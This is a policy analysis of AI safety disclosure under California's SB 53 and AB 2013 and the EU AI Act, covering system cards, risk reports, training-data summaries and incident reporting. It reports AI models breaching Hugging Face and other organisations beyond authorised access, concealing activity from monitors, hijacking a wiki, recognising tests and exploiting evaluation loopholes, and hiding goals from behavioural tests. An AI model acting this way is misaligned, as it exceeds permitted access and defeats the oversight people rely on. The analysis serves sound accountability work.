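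A system card can report many test results and still leave readers unsure why the developer thought the model was safe to release. A useful check, proposed by Samadi, is whether readers can follow the argument from a test result to a safety claim, from that claim to the safeguards, and from the safeguards to the remaining risk. If a link is missing, the card may still be candid, but it gives readers only a summary of the company's judgement.

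The first part of this chain is easy to follow in OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex and cyberattacks:

1. OpenAI reviewed past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently.
2. It chose a test for each skill and set a threshold on each test.
3. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.
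4. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for its "High" category. It could not rule out that the model belonged there, so it applied the safeguards for that category as a precaution.

On two of the tests, the new model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not placed in the category. Readers can infer that the new classification probably rests mainly on the third test, in which the model attacks a simulated network. An expert who thought that test was unrealistic would know which part of the argument to dispute.

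Samadi's work can't show whether the laws improved this kind of reasoning, because only one document in his collection, Meta's report on Muse Spark, came out after SB 53 took effect. The others are OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and Google's documents for Gemini 3 Pro.

A more basic objection would apply even to a perfectly written card. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it has no hidden goals. A model that concealed a goal during testing would produce the same test results as one that never had a hidden goal. They compare what various laws seem to presuppose with what outside evaluators can check, and place SB 53 in the worst of three categories.

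As a remedy, they propose examining the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The experiment required access to the model's internals, which current laws do not give independent evaluators.

Seth and Sankarapu's logical point is sound, but they probably overstate what SB 53 requires. The law calls for a summary of the developer's own risk assessment, which can be honest and useful without proving that a model has no hidden goals. They also write that California dropped civil penalties when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million. Their paper is better evidence about the limits of system cards in general than about cards written under this law.

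Those limits are becoming more important. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment results can show. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from what the model does and writes.

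The disclosure that Astra is harder to monitor is informative, because few companies would choose to advertise this about a new product. It also affects how to interpret a more flattering result. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Some of that drop could come from behaviour that the monitor missed.

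The EU may have encouraged OpenAI to look into this, since the Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office about such changes. OpenAI also had more to explain with Astra because, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it was the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, Anthropic committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, which the law does not require. It did so in the same revision that removed its implied promise to pause. This is the opposite of what we would expect if mandates become a ceiling on disclosure. Saman Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* notes that Anthropic updated the February report on 26 May.

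A system card accompanies one release, while a Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has on the market and any internal model that adds significant risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) calls for a report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis.

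Several of the required contents go well beyond a summary of test results:

- Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why.
- It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.
- It must report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time, and any goals in its safety roadmap that it missed.
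- If its case for going ahead rests largely on how little its models add to the risk from everyone else's, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

Anthropic's coverage of internal models is probably its largest step beyond the law. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models only to Cal OES. Anthropic has promised to publish its analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model adds significant risk. The promise covers at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

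Anthropic also aims to have outside experts review its Risk Reports. A reviewer would see a version with almost no redactions and publish an opinion on the reasoning, the level of risk and whether the public redactions were reasonable. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish anything except confidential details. A reviewer could conclude that Anthropic followed every rule but misjudged the danger, whereas Illinois's audits will check whether a company complied with the law and its own framework.

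The firm commitment is much narrower than this aim. Version 3.1 requires Anthropic to obtain an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is "significantly redacted" if Anthropic's executives, board or trust judge that the redactions stop readers from assessing its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold would therefore not need a review.

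Anthropic therefore decides whether both conditions apply, and it writes the threshold, which it revised in July. Employees provide some check, because many can read the unredacted report and object if the public version leaves out too much. The timing also weakens the review, because reviewers may publish their comments after the company has acted. They receive the report within a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. Anthropic describes the process as an experiment and says it would like reviewers to finish before the board considers the report.

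Risk Reports are evidence against the strong version of the ceiling claim, which is that companies stop at the legal minimum once one exists. They fit better with the prediction that careful developers would look for new ways to stand out. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index lists Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits among the company's strengths.

But Anthropic was already among the most forthcoming developers, and it may have wanted to make up for the promises it dropped in the same revision, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what more reluctant companies will do. Microsoft cited regulation when it made its framework reviews less frequent, as we would expect if a legal minimum acts as a ceiling on disclosure. It may well do so for some companies and not for others. No law would stop Anthropic from ending its series of Risk Reports, so its commitment will be tested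 when a report contains something commercially damaging.

### What California and the EU require about training data

Training-data summaries are a useful comparison because they are public. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI offered to the public in the state, including free products. It covers releases from January 2022 onward and has no minimum company size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The exemptions are narrow and mainly concern security, aviation and defence.

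Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, when developers collected the data and how they cleaned it. The summary must also disclose whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, whether developers bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

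Some of the vagueness comes from the legislature. Shen and colleagues found that the bill originally required "a description" of the datasets. After objections about trade secrets and feasibility, committee amendments changed this to a high-level summary. Later changes let developers give the size of a dataset as a general range. A company that publishes a vague summary may therefore be complying with the law.

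The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a standard template for it in July 2025, which makes companies easier to compare. The template includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10 percent, which is hard to fill in with boilerplate. Illustrators and newspapers could look for their own sites on this list, which AB 2013 does not require.

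In January 2026, Shen and colleagues approved of the common format but thought it was too early to tell whether the required information would be useful enough.

### What developers published in California

OpenAI posted a short document that covers its systems together. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Almost any large developer could publish the same list. The most specific detail Popular AI found is that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

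Google wrote one brief statement covering products from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. In it, the company acknowledges that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", but the word "may" makes this true whatever the datasets contain.

Anthropic's summary was the most detailed of the three that Shen and colleagues examined. The company tried to address every topic in the law and gave some information on how it acquired and processed its data. The researchers still concluded that none of the three summaries was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to lead companies to change their practices. The difference between Anthropic's summary and the others does show that companies can provide more detail under the same law.

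### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen and colleagues attribute the weak results to three fallacies, each of which leaves a gap between a disclosure law and its purpose.

They call the first the specification gap. Legislators hope disclosure will serve a purpose, such as protecting copyright, but require information that cannot serve it. The table gives some of the researchers' examples.

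| What someone wants to know | What they would need | Required by AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the training data include any personal information | A general description | Yes |
| Whether the data include their own name or drawing | A way to ask about one item | No |
| Whether the data represent the people a model will affect | A large random sample or the full dataset | No |
| Whether the people who labelled the data were paid fairly | Information about those workers | No |

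Letting people ask whether a particular item is in the training data would be difficult, as well as unpopular with developers. The simplest method is to search the dataset for an exact copy, but that would miss a translation or paraphrase. Researchers have also shown that a model can reproduce word for word a passage that was not in its training data, so a copyright owner who tested only the model's output could wrongly accuse a company.

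California's AB 2013 sets no penalty for a company that discloses nothing or gets its disclosure wrong, and it puts no agency in charge of enforcement. The state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, which has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, far less than the EU can impose. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure itself, which is much harder than showing that a company used their work.

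Honest disclosure can also cost a developer more than breaking the law. A developer that names its sources may hand evidence to someone suing it over copyright or privacy, so withholding them and paying a small penalty could be rational. California seems to intend some enforcement, since Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money for it. But officials could rarely verify a summary without access to the dataset.

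Even accurate and well-enforced disclosures may change nothing, which the researchers call the impact gap. Most customers won't read them. Those who do may find no alternative, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies may also change their wording instead of their behaviour. After a law required American food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Google's copyright statement similarly warns that the training data may contain protected material, which is safer than finding out which data do.

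This third gap was mostly a forecast in January 2026, when AB 2013 had just taken effect. Shen and colleagues suggest narrowing it by writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret them for the public. Even a vague summary can give readers a starting point. Popular AI points out that an illustrator might learn from one which source to check and when the company was collecting from it.

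Disclosures under SB 53 will probably be more detailed than the training-data summaries published under AB 2013, because safety test results seldom help a copyright plaintiff, SB 53's penalties are larger, and leading developers already published system cards. But both laws list subjects to cover without setting a minimum level of detail, and the training-data summaries show how little some companies will write when they have good reasons to withhold information.

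### xAI's compelled-speech challenge

xAI sued to block AB 2013 just before it took effect. xAI argued that the law is too vague to satisfy due process, that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to speak. The free-speech argument has the widest implications, because every disclosure law forces someone to publish something.

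Its strength depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, would require California to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. California would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and does not go much further than necessary.
- The most lenient test covers factual, uncontroversial information about a product, provided that the duty to disclose it is justified and not unduly burdensome.

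On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, while xAI's challenge continues. He wrote that he might be inclined to think the law met the lenient standard, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient standard outside cases about misleading advertising (extract in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

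xAI's trade-secret argument failed at this stage because it was too general. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that a company has to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field, which xAI had not done. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. xAI could therefore do better later with more specific evidence, though it would have to describe to a court some of what it wants to hide.

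xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where their biases come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of the law, which argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems. The court heard the case on 18 November and, as of 28 November, had not published a decision. Developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions could remain open even after a ruling.

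The decision could still affect safety reporting, because the court may address how judges should evaluate such disclosure requirements, according to Lawfare. SB 53 might be harder to defend than AB 2013 in one respect, because a summary of catastrophic risk includes a company's opinions on a disputed subject, while the size of a dataset is a fact. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of another California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, partly because it made them take positions on controversial questions. California could answer that SB 53 lets developers give their own views of the risk in their own words.

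California defends AB 2013 partly by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions. At the hearing, Popular AI reports, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. If California wins because the law requires so little, it may find it harder to insist later that a summary like OpenAI's or Google's is too vague.

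## Reports that go to regulators and not to the public

Training-data summaries are public, if vague, but some of the most detailed safety reporting under the new laws is confidential. Anyone who reads only public documents will therefore underestimate how much developers now disclose. The first serious test of the confidential channels came in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Both companies apparently told EU officials before the public, but outsiders still know very little about what the companies told the officials.

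### The confidential channels

| Channel | What the developer sends | Who reads it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (EU) | Its full case for treating a model's risks as acceptable | AI Office | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Internal-use summary (California) | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses itself | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
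| Incident report (California) | Four items, including a short description | Cal OES, and any other officials with whom it or the Attorney General shares the report | Anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 |
| Incident report (EU) | Up to nine items, including a root-cause analysis | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing, unless the developer or officials reveal it |
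| Request for information (EU) | Answers to the AI Office's questions | AI Office | Nothing, unless the developer or officials reveal it |

The AI Office also talks to developers about their Model Reports and safety practices. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Office has said the dialogues will continue and may intensify, and it could use its formal powers if the talks do not resolve its concerns.

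Such talks could improve a company's safety practices without the public learning much about it. If the Office persuaded a developer to set a stricter threshold, readers might see a new number in a framework summary without learning why it had changed, or they might not see a summary at all. A public summary that lacks detail is therefore weak evidence that the full report lacks it too.

California protects internal-use summaries even more strictly than incident reports. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention sharing internal-use summaries. The annual public report does not have to cover the summaries either.

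This arrangement seems poor if the summaries contain anything important. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the expertise to handle such information. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing.

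Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company may assess its models less rigorously if it only has to report when it carries out an assessment. SB 53 could have this effect because it requires summaries of "any" assessment of internal use but sets no minimum standard for one. A developer must describe in its public framework how it manages the risks of internal use, so it cannot avoid the subject entirely. But the description could be vague, and the public does not see the summaries needed to check it.

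### What an incident report contains

An incident report in California must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could probably fit all of this on one page.

The EU expects much more. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that a developer following the Code must report to the best of its knowledge. The initial report covers seven, including the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. The developer must add the other two later: a root-cause analysis, including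 any failed safeguards, and any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses.

A company might, for example, report near misses to a regulator but not to the public. Near misses can show that an accident was foreseeable, which could be useful to anyone suing the company. The Commission tries to encourage candour by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

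After the OpenAI incident, Arnold and Llerena said outsiders needed to know how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and what safeguards it would add before it resumed testing. A complete EU report should answer at least some of these questions, but a developer can supply the four items California requires without answering any of them.

California's incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) adds that even the versions sent to legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets. The anonymised annual report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. It is first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

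### What the companies disclosed in summer 2026

| Date in 2026 | Public disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announces that an AI agent breached its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| By 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report, and OpenAI adds seven bullet points to its announcement |
| By 31 July | Anthropic discloses that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three organisations |
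| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, report on the OpenAI incident |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms a separate incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI did. At the time, it did not know which model was involved, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Hugging Face's later report was much longer than OpenAI's update, although Fortune (2026) says OpenAI contributed to the report and promised to publish more of its own account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details so others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

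OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research access to investigate, which went well beyond what SB 53 requires, but it limited what they could examine. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, so readers learned a lot about the models but much less about the company.

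Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a reposted news article of uncertain origin, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. Neither company's notification is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained more than the announcements that followed.

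The German wiki incident is a clearer example of what confidentiality hides. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leaders knew about it weeks before the company commented publicly. Without the filing date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident in time.

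It is also unclear which deadline applied. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that a model can behave in ways nobody intended without causing measurable harm, and the Code sets no obvious deadline for that. OpenAI called for industry standards for reporting such cases and promised its own disclosure framework.

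### Why California officials thought SB 53 did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The agency later told Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, that SB 53 does not require companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Nobody appears to have been hurt, so only the category that does not require actual harm, deception by a model, could apply. It has three conditions, all of which must hold:

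- The model must have used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena considered this arguable in July, when little was public. METR's finding that the agents had concealed some of their activity makes it more plausible.
- The deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as excluding such tests. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke this behaviour. Their reading fits the wording better.
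- The incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the incident caused limited financial harm and was far removed from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

A developer may need to investigate for weeks before it knows whether a model was being deceptive or what the incident implies about future risk. Arnold and Llerena object that companies should not need this kind of information to decide whether to report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

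Legislators deliberately created at least part of this gap. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face case. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

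Cal OES doesn't consider the Hugging Face incident a critical safety incident, so its first annual report may leave out the best-known AI incident of the year. A report with few or no incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong, that the definition excluded most of what did, or that companies had failed to report. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

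*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. It concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The summer's events support this conclusion, because state legislators had to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to make public.

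### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know:

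- how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, including through physical security
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

The second and third subjects are especially useful because public documents contain the least information about them. OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, uses the word "may" for outside testing, which leaves it to the company's discretion. Officials can ask how often the company used outside testers and what those testers were allowed to see, which the public can't learn from the framework.

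Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not sent requests to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company that received no request may therefore have satisfied the Office in private, so even a public list of recipients would not reliably show which companies had been under suspicion.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. According to Wilson Sonsini, inaccurate answers can also lead to fines. The unraveling argument depends on protection against false statements, and the threat of fines provides some of it.

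In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the summer's incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the dispute over whether the Act covered the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office made its requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

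That judgement is some evidence that the duty to answer adds information, at least for the regulator. But it comes from a news report, and the Office has not published its reasons. The judgement is also consistent with the voluntary documents being informative about what the models did but omitting security and management, which OpenAI had kept outside the METR and Redwood investigation.

By late November, the Commission had asked for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, citing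 people who had spoken to Bloomberg. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

The Commission may not have had the authority to demand some of these answers. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. Küsters also concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

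A Commission official told Euronews that the Office will not police testing as such. The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, which is no longer just a research matter. Euronews reported that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

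The comparison makes sense as policy but is weaker as a reading of the law. The Act's duties apply to models on the market, and a company does not obviously place a model on the market by losing control of it. Scannell called that interpretation "a bit of a stretch". The Commission might do better to argue that the incidents revealed poor security or risk assessment that also affected the companies' released models, which the Act clearly covers. Stanciuc reports a related argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

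California's SB 53 clearly covers models that developers use internally, but it defines reportable incidents narrowly and allows very short reports. The EU requires much fuller reports, but may not require them for unreleased models. Developers might therefore not have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face in either jurisdiction, even though it involved a model more capable than any then available to the public.

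### Franker reports that outsiders cannot check

Confidential reports should be more candid than public ones, because developers risk less by making them. OpenAI faced a lawsuit from a legal nonprofit, among other consequences, after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A confidential report reduces that penalty. It also avoids alerting competitors to a new capability. In Ding's model, the risk of alerting them is one reason advanced laboratories withhold warnings. And some details of a security failure could help attackers if a company published them before fixing the problem.

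So far, nobody outside the AI Office can tell whether companies have been more candid in private. Regnier stressed that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take, which suggests that officials read the reports closely, but not that they were satisfied with them.

Officials also depend on companies to notice and report what went wrong. Hugging Face detected the breach of its systems before OpenAI connected the breach to its own testing, and The Next Web credits outside researchers with finding the wiki incident. Euronews reports that the Commission's panel of independent scientific advisers has raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported. Signatories of an open letter described by Uuk object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and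 test results.

Public disclosure lets many more people spot mistakes. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face incident, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors who asked questions in public. A small government office would struggle to match that range of expertise, and its staff cannot consult most of these people about a confidential report. Confidentiality is therefore easiest to justify for technical details and early warnings, and becomes harder to justify once a company has fixed the problem.

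Regulators could publish some information without making companies less candid, such as the number of reports, the date each one arrived, the type of incident and whether the developer met its deadline. California's rules cover so few companies that even this might identify a developer, but that would do little harm when the company has already confirmed the incident. Regnier could have given the date of OpenAI's report on the wiki without revealing technical details, and readers could then have judged whether the company was late.

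## What happens when a developer is accused of breaking its published framework

Outsiders can compare a published framework with what the developer did, which they can't do with a confidential report. In 2026 critics twice accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, first over GPT-5.3-Codex and then over the models that attacked Hugging Face. Both disputes depended on what a few words meant, and neither had led to a known penalty under SB 53 by early December.

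### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, a first for the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating triggers several protections. One covers large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI and is meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had gone ahead without that protection.

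OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had already set out its defence in the model's system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted it "could give the impression" that every internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It judged that Codex lacked that ability.

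OpenAI conceded much of the rest. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the use had occurred, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. So if the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably broke it.

OpenAI's reading holds only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts. Elsewhere in the same card, it described the model's hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers also saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. This mixed evidence was a weak basis for deciding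 that a safeguard was unnecessary.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same view. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The criticism is fair even if OpenAI's reading was sincere, because SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework at any time, provided it publishes and justifies material changes.

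California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not publicly brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The same month, The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that he was expanding his staff's AI expertise and that the state had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products. Bonta may have investigated the complaint and found no violation, or never pursued it. Either way, other developers still do not know how California would interpret an ambiguous promise.

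### A similar accusation against Google

Google faced a less publicised complaint in the same month. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

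Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run further tests, which showed that a launch would be safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, with a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

Google may have tested the model as it promised but left users without any account of the results for seven days. The benchmark score more than doubled, which looks like a material increase, although a puzzle test is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders could raise the question only because the framework named a trigger and the score was public.

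### Whether an internal model was "Critical"

The July dispute involved a much stronger promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, until it has specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts said the models behind the Hugging Face attack appeared to have reached that level.

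There are two ways for a model to qualify:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the framework's threshold, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several unknown flaws. But he noted that the first definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these exploits met that requirement. Meeting it might take a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

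That doubt affects only the first definition. To show that the second doesn't apply, OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended, that the attack strategy was not new, or that the models had more than a general goal. It made none of these arguments to Nolan. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

OpenAI had a reason to avoid the label, because accepting it would have triggered the halt. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that a similar rule there created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

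In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This was a step towards what the framework promised, but OpenAI did not place any model in the Critical category until it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Readers still don't know whether OpenAI thought the July models fell short of the Critical definition, or why.

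The legal position had also changed since February, because OpenAI's compliance framework, published in May, does not repeat the promise to halt. Even conclusive proof that a model was Critical might therefore not have shown a breach of the framework that California can enforce. But the February defence had become harder to use because, as Johnston pointed out, models that attacked another company for days would seem to have long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's own reading, its voluntary policy now called for the misalignment safeguards.

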